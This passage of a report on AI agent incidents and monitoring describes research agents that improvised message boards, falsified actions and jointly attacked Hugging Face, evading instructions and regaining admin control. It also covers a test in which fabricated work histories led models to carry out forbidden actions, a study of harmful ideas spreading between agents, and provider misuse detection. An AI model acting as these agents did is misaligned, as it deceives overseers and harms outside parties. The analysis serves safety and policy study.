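The records also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents communicated elsewhere. Agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small test. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could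 remove non-public information from their report, although they did not believe it had removed anything important that the report doesn't mention.

It is also unclear how much of the growth was contagion. A different group of agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder did not know about it. OpenAI reports that the research model was trained while the earlier message board existed, and that this training rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Agents with that shared history could start messaging without picking up the idea from one another.

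The early numbers fit a mixture of the two. The number of agents grew from one to 53 in three hours, doubling about every half hour, but rose by only 23 in the next three. Perhaps most of the agents that were already looking for help in the same place found the board quickly. The later shift to attacking Hugging Face is better evidence of contagion, because agents dropped other projects after reading that the method worked.

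### An epidemic model of agents

In a September 2026 study, Wu and colleagues at Tencent offer an explanation for incidents like this one. One agent deviates by accident, which they call a mutation, and other agents adopt its strategy and pass it on. Some recover, either by correcting themselves or because someone isolates or resets them. The deviation is a change in an agent's working history during one session, not in the underlying model.

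The model shows why a rare deviation can still be likely to happen somewhere. If each decision has a probability p of starting one, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one in M decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each decision has, for illustration, a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful deviation, the chance of at least one is 1% over a thousand decisions and 63% over a hundred thousand. How far the strategy then spreads depends on its reproduction number, the average number of other agents that pick it up from each agent using it. Making deviations rarer delays the first case but doesn't limit the spread that follows.

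To measure how readily agents adopt a harmful strategy, Wu and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios on subjects such as refunds, medical privacy and software releases. In each, an agent could look up why a certain action was forbidden, then either take that action or choose a safe alternative. They ran every scenario as a legitimate task, as a direct request for the forbidden action, and as unfinished work. In the last version, the agent received a history, written by a model with weakened refusals, that already contained the harmful request and ended as the forbidden action was about to run. The only new instruction was "Continue". The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the forbidden action.

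| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unsafe work history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 rejected most direct requests but carried out more than half of the same actions when they looked like work in progress. A developer who tested only direct requests would overestimate the model's resistance. Qwen already complied with nearly every direct request, so the small difference in its results doesn't mean much.

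The histories had the most effect when they included a complete, ready-to-run action. Wu and colleagues shortened some histories and gave them to two of the models. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in six of its 60 shortened runs, and in all six the history still contained a complete action. DeepSeek caused no harm in its 60, but mostly because it stalled or left the work unresolved.

Each percentage in the table comes from 20 runs. A model that causes no harm in 20 legitimate tasks could still have a true rate of harm as high as about 14%, so the test cannot show that first deviations are rare. The test also supplied the unsafe history directly, as if it were the agent's own earlier work, whereas agents on a message board have to find a stranger's message and decide to act on it. The researchers did not show a self-sustaining outbreak. They say that doing so would require tracking, across a whole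 population, who read what and what each reader then passed on.

### Ideas that recruit

Earlier researchers had shown that attackers can write text or alter images so that agents copy them to one another. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread by persuasion instead. They had teams of six agents work on a coding project and instructed one agent in each team to hold an idea and spread it. Some ideas were mostly benign, such as protecting whales, and others were harmful, such as AI supremacy over humans. The researchers had another model rewrite the instructions over many rounds to find versions that spread well. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

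Ideas spread between agents. In a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, agents began discussing whales and started a project to preserve whale sounds. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and idle agents were more susceptible than agents that already had a task.

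The team's layout also affected whether ideas spread. In one arrangement, the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could then reach the rest. Most ideas failed to spread beyond that second agent. This matters because the researchers had built the first agent to recruit others, whereas an epidemic requires the recruits to do so too. Ideas spread further in a separate experiment, where agents met briefly in a chain and lost their working memory between meetings. The ideas persisted because agents wrote them into files and told the next agent to copy them.

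A short warning about such ideas in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and that more capable models may be harder to infect.

The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely too much on either finding. Its agents ran on highly capable models, and nearly all the long-standing participants on the board joined the attack. What they read there seemed likely to help with their own tasks, so they needed less persuading than an agent asked to drop its coding project for whales. They also went to great lengths to get around instructions to use only the intended route to a solution. A warning about strange ideas might therefore not stop an agent from accepting a useful shortcut.

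### A worked example and its assumptions

Suppose an agent that has adopted a harmful strategy contacts eight other agents an hour, each of them has a 0.3 chance of adopting it, and the first agent stays active for one hour. These numbers are invented.

R = 8 × 0.3 × 1 = 2.4

If each case leads to an average of 2.4 more (R = 2.4), one case produces 2.4 new cases, then about 6, then about 14. If the operator stops each agent after 20 minutes, R falls to 0.8 and the spread dies out. At 25 minutes R is 1, so the spread shrinks only if agents are stopped sooner. Isolation can't prevent what an agent passes on before it is stopped, just as isolating people once they have symptoms can't prevent infections they have already transmitted.

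For comparison, OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning behaviour. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In this example, R would be 1.2 if agents were stopped after 30 minutes and 2.4 if they were stopped after an hour. Real values could be much higher or lower, but a response designed for human staff may be too slow for agents that exchange messages constantly.

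The calculation assumes that each contact gives the strategy a separate chance to spread to a new agent. In a small team, an agent may keep messaging the same few agents. If it sends four messages to each of two agents, and each message independently has a 0.3 chance of success, it will infect 1.5 agents on average instead of 2.4. A shared board raises R because a post remains after the operator stops its author. Suppose one new agent reads the post every hour for ten hours, with the same 0.3 chance of adopting the strategy. That adds three cases on average, bringing R to 3.8 even though the operator stopped the author after 20 minutes. Stopping authors sooner cannot bring R below 3 unless someone also removes the post.

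Agents also differ in susceptibility. Suppose half of them adopt the strategy 60% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 0.3, and if agents meet at random, R is still 2.4. But if the susceptible half contact only one another, R among them is 8 × 0.6 × 1 = 4.8, and stopping agents after 20 minutes reduces it only to 1.6. The operator would have to stop them in less than 12.5 minutes to bring R below 1. Wu and colleagues account for these differences with a matrix of how many new cases each type of agent causes among each type. They replace R with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures growth per generation.

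Something like this probably happened on the board. Agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for help there, and some of those with the same task formed teams. But not every agent was susceptible. The online version of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, describes one agent that recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part.

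Relapse can also undo containment. Suppose the operator stops agents after 20 minutes and restarts them, but one in four finds the strategy again in a file after each restart. Each agent then has an average of 1.33 active periods, and R rises from 0.8 to 1.07. OpenAI saw something similar when it erased the first message board on 6 July and agents had built another by 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left in the shared store to regain administrator control of it. Deleting that material would have closed this route, but the tendency to improvise message boards came from training, so clearing the store could not remove it. Wu and colleagues' model does not cover this because it treats the underlying AI model as fixed.

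### What it costs to slow the spread

Blocking communication between agents is least disruptive when they don't need to cooperate. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found one in which two supposedly separate agents could exchange data over a default network. Turning off the receiving agent's network blocked the exchange, and the agent could still run code on its own machine. The same kind of transfer failed in a different tool that gave each agent its own network.

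Closing a channel between agents is more disruptive when the channel also has a legitimate use. OpenAI's agents used the shared store to install software for their tasks. After the incident, the company removed the store from that research environment, which closed the channel but also took away the agents' use of it for installing software.

In teams of agents that are meant to cooperate, a defence has to distinguish harmful messages from useful ones. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier study cited by Wu and colleagues, found that defences against spreading malicious instructions can also impair collaboration. In an invented example, a filter that stops 70% of harmful messages would lower R from 2.4 to 0.72. If it also wrongly stopped 5% of useful messages, a team exchanging 10,000 useful messages a day would lose 500 of them daily, even when there was no outbreak.

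Wu and colleagues suggest a narrower check, which would interfere less. Agents could share information freely but would need fresh authorisation before acting on another agent's plan when the action has serious consequences. Checking who sent the message is not enough, because a trusted agent may have adopted the harmful strategy. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which teams of agents coped better with a faulty member when they challenged each other's work or an inspector reviewed their messages. Such reviews take time and computing power, even when nothing is wrong.

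Training agents to be more resistant involves a similar trade-off. Agents trained to distrust messages from unknown peers would be harder to recruit, but they might also ignore a correct warning or a useful bug report. OpenAI had taught its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes this led them to improvise their own channels. It plans to train its models to handle messages from unverified channels more safely.

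Wu and colleagues have not tested their proposed defences. They recommend comparing groups of agents with resistance training, isolation, both or neither, and measuring false alarms and lost cooperation as well as the harm prevented.

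## Counting AI incidents across a population

If a defence against harmful agents works, there should be fewer incidents for a given amount of use. Checking this requires a reliable count of incidents, which nobody has for most kinds of AI harm. Two public databases collect AI incidents from news stories, and a few laws require companies to report some of their own. Both sources miss many cases, and the share they miss changes over time. A rising total may therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists.

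### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database collects news reports submitted by the public. Editors decide whether each report describes a new incident or adds to one already listed. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also uses news reports but gathers them automatically.

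Several things must happen before either database records a harm. The victim must notice it and realise that AI was involved, which was hard for customers of dating apps that advertised their profiles as human. A journalist must then hear of it and think it worth a story, and the database must include that story. Suppose that one victim in five recognises AI's part in the harm, one in twenty of those reaches a journalist, and the database includes half of the resulting stories. With these invented numbers, it records one harm in 200. If journalists cover twice as many of these cases, the count doubles even though the amount of harm is the same.

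Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse harm. Entries also vary enormously in how many instances they cover. The researchers looked for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the AI Incident Database they found two entries for 2024, covering two people, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two broad stories about large numbers of users or chatbots accounted for nearly all of the increase in instances. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77, but after removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers were left with one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

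A mandatory register does not rely on journalists to report incidents. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and total mileage every year, with penalties for failing to report. The register therefore records both incidents and exposure. However, it covers only one state and one kind of harm, and it still depends on companies reporting honestly.

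Most uses of AI have nothing comparable. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, attended by federal staff and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshops' findings with a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six kinds: whether a system still works, whether its service is steady, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what its large-scale effects are. Incident reporting is useful for all six, but participants complained that it depended too much on news coverage. Some did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Each incident database also applies its own criteria, so adding their totals would not give a meaningful figure.

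### Why counts can rise while risk falls

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a system 10 million times in one year, it causes two harms per million uses, and a database records one harm in ten. That makes 20 harms and two records. The next year there are 40 million uses and one harm per million, and the database records one harm in five. That makes 40 harms and eight records. Recorded harms have quadrupled and actual harms have doubled, while the risk per use has halved.

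Mengesha and colleagues think something similar happened with chatbots. They estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm people in the US had with chatbots, and in how many the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
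| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

These figures depend heavily on one company's data. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate applies that percentage to every month and every company, so the estimated number of these conversations grows only in proportion to the number of users. The falling share of harmful responses is based on OpenAI's own tests of its models on difficult conversations. If chatbots respond better in ordinary conversations than in those tests, both harm totals are too high. Google had published no comparable data for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

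The researchers report medium confidence. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they found about a 59% chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that both rose, and a 32% chance that the data could not settle the question. On the central estimate, the number of harmful conversations still increased by 1.6 million. A crisis line has to plan for that increase, although the falling rate matters to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot.

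### Three corrections and six phases

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* attempts to recover the underlying risk from news-based counts by correcting them in three steps.

1. **Delay.** The researchers estimate how long reports usually take to appear, then scale up the count for recent months. If 40% of incidents normally appear within a month, eight reports for last month suggest about 20 incidents.
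2. **Exposure.** They divide by the amount of use. For self-driving cars this is miles driven. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people, so the researchers count stars on GitHub, the bookmarks that users give to software projects. They use eight popular deepfake tools and halve the weight of a star every 24 months.
3. **Media attention.** For deepfakes, they use Google search interest to estimate how far attention alone raises the count, and keep what is left. For self-driving cars, they judged surges in attention too brief to matter.

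The third step can remove real harm from the data, because people also search for deepfakes when deepfakes are doing more damage.

A set of rules then assigns each month to one of six phases, based on how the corrected risk compares with the average for that kind of incident and on its recent trend.

| Phase | What it is meant to describe | Level | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, though some may have gone unseen | None | – |
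| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | Low | Rising |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | Any | Rising |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A rate that stays high | High | Flat or falling |
| Endemic, mitigated | Continuing incidents, but fewer and less severe | Middle | Flat or falling |
| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent and mild incidents | Low | Flat or falling |

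A harm can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. The phases are meant to guide policy. For example, a regulator might only watch for a harm with no recorded cases, but investigate one that is expanding rapidly.

The rules are cruder than the descriptions. A low but rising rate fits both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The level is relative to the harm's own history, so a harm that has always been common can still be rated as middling. The rules also don't use information about safeguards, so "mitigated" is only a guess from the numbers.

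### The test on self-driving cars

The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars because they could compare its results with the DMV's records. From July 2014 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database held 75 self-driving incidents, based on 565 reports. On average, a report came 170 days after the event. The fitted delay curve has a median of only about 17 days, which suggests that a minority of very late reports raised the average. The database recorded no self-driving incidents in 57% of the months.

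The two sources overlapped for 85 months. The DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than four incidents. Their monthly counts were barely correlated (r = 0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not help much. The researchers then assigned each month to a phase twice, once from each source. The two results agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

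κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

In 46 of the months, the phases could not match because the database had no incidents while the DMV did. In the 39 months when they could have matched, they did so only 13 times. Companies also have to report minor collisions to the DMV that no newspaper would cover, which helps explain the mismatch, but a regulator who had only the database would still have been misled.

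Mileage data were available only from December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the database's incident count was flat, while incidents per million miles fell. The researchers take this as a sign that growing use, rather than worsening safety, explains the incident numbers. However, a trend at least this strong would appear more than a quarter of the time if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274), so the data are compatible with cars becoming safer but do not show that they did.

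### Why the researchers prefer experts

After the algorithm failed, the researchers read the incident reports themselves. They left out Teslas, because a human was supposed to be supervising the car, and focused on California, where nearly all the remaining incidents had happened. Three events stood out: the first incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo in February 2016; the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022; and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. The researchers say these events matched two of the most important shifts in the DMV data.

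They conclude that experts should decide the phase, with the statistics as one of their sources. An expert can use facts that don't appear in a monthly count, such as which cars drive themselves and whether a company has just suspended its fleet. The study's conference abstract describes the framework as a way to structure expert judgement rather than replace it.

The study's evidence against the algorithm is stronger than its evidence for the experts. The researchers did the reading themselves, with the DMV data available, and no independent panel took part. They also assumed that companies do not let their cars become more dangerous, so that risk rises and falls with the miles driven. Under that assumption, an expert could detect a new fleet but not a bad software update, and the researchers acknowledge that they found changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. A better test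 would give several experts only the news reports and then compare their answers with the DMV data.

The deepfake case is another example of judgement overriding the rules. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. After the corrections, the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed above average for the remaining 43 months. This result held under changes to most of the model's settings. However, every version relied on GitHub stars, so the consistent result does not show that stars are a good measure of use.

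Under the six-phase rules, those 43 months counted as "endemic, mitigated". The researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk of deepfakes at a structural level. This is sensible but open to dispute, because the same study links a TikTok policy of August 2020 to a large fall in risk. However, the database had hardly any deepfake incidents at the time, so the fall is weak evidence either way. Later government measures, including the EU AI Act, showed no benefit. The researchers think mitigation depends on whether anyone is in a position to act. Uber immediately suspended its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018, but nobody can recall deepfake software that users have copied thousands of times.

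Such labels can spread quickly. In early 2026, a blog post by the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues' framework has looser data requirements and compares two periods instead of classifying every month. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure from the best evidence available, whether direct measurement, a combination of partial sources or a range supplied by experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer. Otherwise, the analyst uses the trends in harm and exposure to assign one of four trajectories.

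| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The chatbot case counts as "mitigating" even though total harm grew, so the label is easy to misread. Comparing whole years also hides any spike that begins and ends between the years compared.

The framework's option to give no answer is useful for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose what they use and their failed attempts go unreported. The phase study, which shares three authors with theirs, reached a firm result for deepfakes by accepting GitHub stars as a measure of exposure. The two studies asked different questions, but "unclassifiable" is the more believable answer for fraud, because stars are a poor measure of how many people receive a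 fake video from a fraudster.

### Looking for trouble before it becomes an incident

Incident databases record failures only after someone has noticed them. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes measuring ordinary use instead, in the hope of finding early signs of harm. Whenever a professional such as a doctor or loan officer consults an AI system, a second AI model would fill in a standard record of the request, the recommendation, the reasons given and how serious a mistake would be. The second model would also score how well the recommendation fits the applicable policy and how well evidence supports the reasons. The record would also show whether the professional rejected the recommendation and, if so, what they chose instead.

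A bank could then find that advice about applicants with a past bankruptcy is often poorly supported, before enough bad decisions accumulate for anyone to notice. The record would also solve the problem of exposure, because it would include the uses that went well. Tempest-Walters compares this with cholesterol testing. Researchers could reliably link cholesterol to heart disease only after laboratories made their measurements comparable.

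So far he has tried the method on 19 fictional rheumatology cases, each with treatment plans from two AI models and a board of specialists. The judging model scored all 57 plans twice, giving the same policy score both times for 84% of them and the same evidence score for 81%. This consistency is necessary but doesn't show that the scores are correct. On average, the judge gave GPT-4's plans a higher evidence score than the specialists' plans, probably because the specialists justified theirs briefly and relied on evidence outside the guideline the judge was using. Nobody has yet tested whether low scores predict harm to patients.

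Even if they do, the method needs a written policy, a body of evidence and a responsible professional who reviews the advice. The method suits hospitals and banks, but it would not have caught the dating fraud, where the operator caused the harm.

### What the law requires companies to report

California, the European Union and New York have all passed laws that require reports of serious AI incidents.

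| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
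| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and operators | National authorities | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Incident reporting will presumably start only when those duties do. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

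SB 53, which took effect first of the two state laws with dates above, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the "critical safety incidents" these developers must report. They include unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or loss of control over the model, that leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis defines as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls also counts. Every three months, developers with revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from internal use of their models. A violation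 can cost them up to $1 million. The law firm O'Melveny notes that members of the public can also report incidents.

These thresholds are high enough to exclude the best-known agent incident. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state official said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that covered the hearing, SB 53 applies to a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and the agents were being evaluated. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either.

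Mengesha and colleagues make the same complaint about the EU, where the definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. This narrow definition keeps the paperwork manageable, but it means regulators see mostly rare disasters. They need many years of reports to detect a trend, and they miss the smaller failures that might have helped them anticipate the disasters.

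OpenAI now wants California to broaden its AI safety law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential data. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals have not changed what companies must report.

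### How long disclosure took in 2026

By the companies' own accounts, Hugging Face told the public about the attack on it five days after the attack began, and OpenAI announced its own part after ten. Both delays were short compared with the 170-day average for self-driving incidents in the news-based database. The earlier warning signs took much longer to become public. Agents first left notes for one another on 12 May, and OpenAI described this in a report in late August, more than three months later.

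Other incidents also came out late. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The press revealed another incident in September, when Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local.

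A legal reporting deadline might not have made much difference. Suppose SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. If the security alarm of 27 June counted as discovery, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the attack began. A deadline that starts at discovery does not speed up discovery, and it may give a company a reason to delay deciding what it has found.

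### Under-reporting and the case for publishing

It is hard to say how well companies comply with SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A low number of reports could mean that few serious incidents occur, that companies do not detect them, or that companies detect them but do not report them.

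Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias, such as constant under-reporting, largely cancels out when one compares two periods in the same way. If a register always records one incident in ten, its count still doubles when incidents double. But reporting changed a lot in 2026. New duties came into force, and after July companies had more reason to search old test records and journalists had more reason to ask about them. A higher count for late 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that agents were becoming more dangerous.

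Regulators could encourage fuller reporting by keeping reports confidential. A company that expects a lawsuit or a damaging headline has little reason to report a near miss voluntarily. Incident records can also reveal security weaknesses that others could exploit. Rao and colleagues add that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that timestamps combined with details of an agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user. California keeps its quarterly risk summaries confidential, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. The state's emergency office must report on incidents to the Legislature and the governor, but under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

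As a result, outsiders cannot check whether the law works, and other companies cannot learn from the failure. EU authorities likewise have no duty to combine or publish the reports they receive. Voluntary disclosure only partly solves this problem, because the company decides what outsiders may examine. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company handled the incident.

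*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends legal protection for companies that report near misses, and reporting deadlines of 24 hours for the most severe incidents and up to 15 days for the mildest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that how California sorts the incident information it receives is one of the choices that will shape its system for years.

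Regulators could keep the technical details confidential but publish the number of incidents of each type and the amount of use over which they occurred. They could also publish the dates when each incident began, when the company detected it and when it filed the report. California already collects most of this information for self-driving cars. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain for the most advanced models, because only a handful of companies make them and readers could often guess which company a report was about.

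## Detecting harmful use in a provider's own records

A provider can report only the incidents it notices, and its own records give it the best chance of noticing them. Those records show misuse that no victim or journalist reports, such as a fraudster's drafts and an attacker's failed attempts. But harmful users are so rare among harmless ones that even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms. Providers publish too little for outsiders to judge how well they handle these false alarms.

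### From a message to a decision

A customer who tells an agent to check a long list of websites for weak login pages may be a security firm with its clients' permission, or a thief. First, a classifier, which is a model trained to recognise one kind of harm, scores both the request and the agent's reply. The provider can block the reply if the score is very high, or only flag the session for later review if it is middling. Some providers also use probes, which check the model's internal activity for warning signs instead of its words.

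A single message rarely shows whether an account is being used for harm. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the high-risk accounts differed from the rest in how the operator coordinated the work, or orchestration, and no longer in technical skill. Anthropic updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover the behaviour it had found.

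Orchestration is easier to see across a whole session or several accounts, so the second stage groups activity. A provider can link accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or nearly identical instructions, and judge them together. In the dating case, the volume of requests drew attention.

People then review what the software has found. In the login example, they would look for signs that the clients had given permission and check what the agent did after finding a weak page. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators then establish what the user was doing and how, identify the user where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the company's defences. For lesser violations, Anthropic may only warn a user or suspend access (Anthropic, 2025). Google similarly uses classifiers, builds protections into its Gemini models and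 disables accounts.

Investigators learn of some cases from sources other than the classifiers. Anthropic's also take leads from partner organisations and public sources, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's system as having two halves, its own detection and user reports.

A provider can sometimes see harmful activity that nobody else can. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, then rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it. A victim's security product can't track the software after that, but the provider still has a record of the rebuilding, as long as the group keeps using its model.

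### What providers keep and who can read it

A classifier can score a message and discard it, but a provider needs stored records to group accounts and review them. Providers change their terms often. Under the terms in force in late 2025, Anthropic erased deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. If a chat broke its rules, Anthropic could keep the chat for up to two years and its classifier scores for up to seven. OpenAI kept requests from customers' own software for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Both companies let some business customers arrange to have nothing stored.

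Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI could not freely browse conversations. Anthropic staff could read one if the user had submitted it as feedback, or if the safety team needed it to enforce the rules. OpenAI also let outside contractors, bound by confidentiality, read conversations to investigate abuse.

Short retention protects the many users who did nothing wrong, but it limits what investigators can recover. Suppose a fraud runs for 90 days and a bank alerts the provider on day 100. If the provider keeps unflagged records for 30 days, investigators can see only the last 20 days of the fraud. They cannot see its beginning or find accounts that the operator abandoned in the first two months.

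The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions data-retention issues with the Claude Fable model among the causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. A provider that keeps more data for its investigators may therefore lose business to one that keeps less.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read millions of conversations. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could leak from such a system, sets out how it works:

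1. A model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with few chats or users, for example those with fewer than 50 chats, and a model summarises the rest.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1, which means it contains direct identifiers such as a name, to 5, which means it contains only general details.

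Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe common uses, but little evidence of how well it handles rare or disguised ones. The researchers also had a model check for private details at each stage, and found almost none in the final summaries.

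That privacy test measured accidental leaks, which are easier to prevent than deliberate ones. A minimum of 50 chats hides a person only if the other 49 come from other people. If an attacker wrote those 49, the summary would describe one stranger's chat and 49 the attacker already knew. Also requiring a minimum number of users makes this attack harder, though one person can open several accounts.

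Clio revealed a network of automated accounts that wrote spam to push websites up in search results, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It also showed that the classifiers had missed some harmful requests in translation tasks and flagged harmless questions about combat in fantasy games. To act on a finding like the spam network, staff have to trace the cluster back to particular accounts, so those users lose the anonymity that the summaries provide.

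Minimum group sizes hide rare harms along with private details. Suppose 10,000 dangerous users each have one revealing chat, and their plans fall into 500 kinds with 20 chats each. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio would show none of these plans. Lowering the minimum to 10 would reveal all 500 kinds, but would also expose small groups of people, such as those who share an unusual illness.

A summary can also repeat an operator's false description of a service. If a fraudster presents a scam as a companion service, the summary may well describe it as role-play. Clio might still show unusually many near-identical companions, but an analyst would need other evidence, such as a victim's complaint, to know that anyone was being deceived.

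### What the threat reports disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on misuse they have found. OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes the two influence operations covered in OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026. The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, apparently with local employees who did not know whom they worked for. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under invented bylines. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it banned or who ultimately ran the operations.

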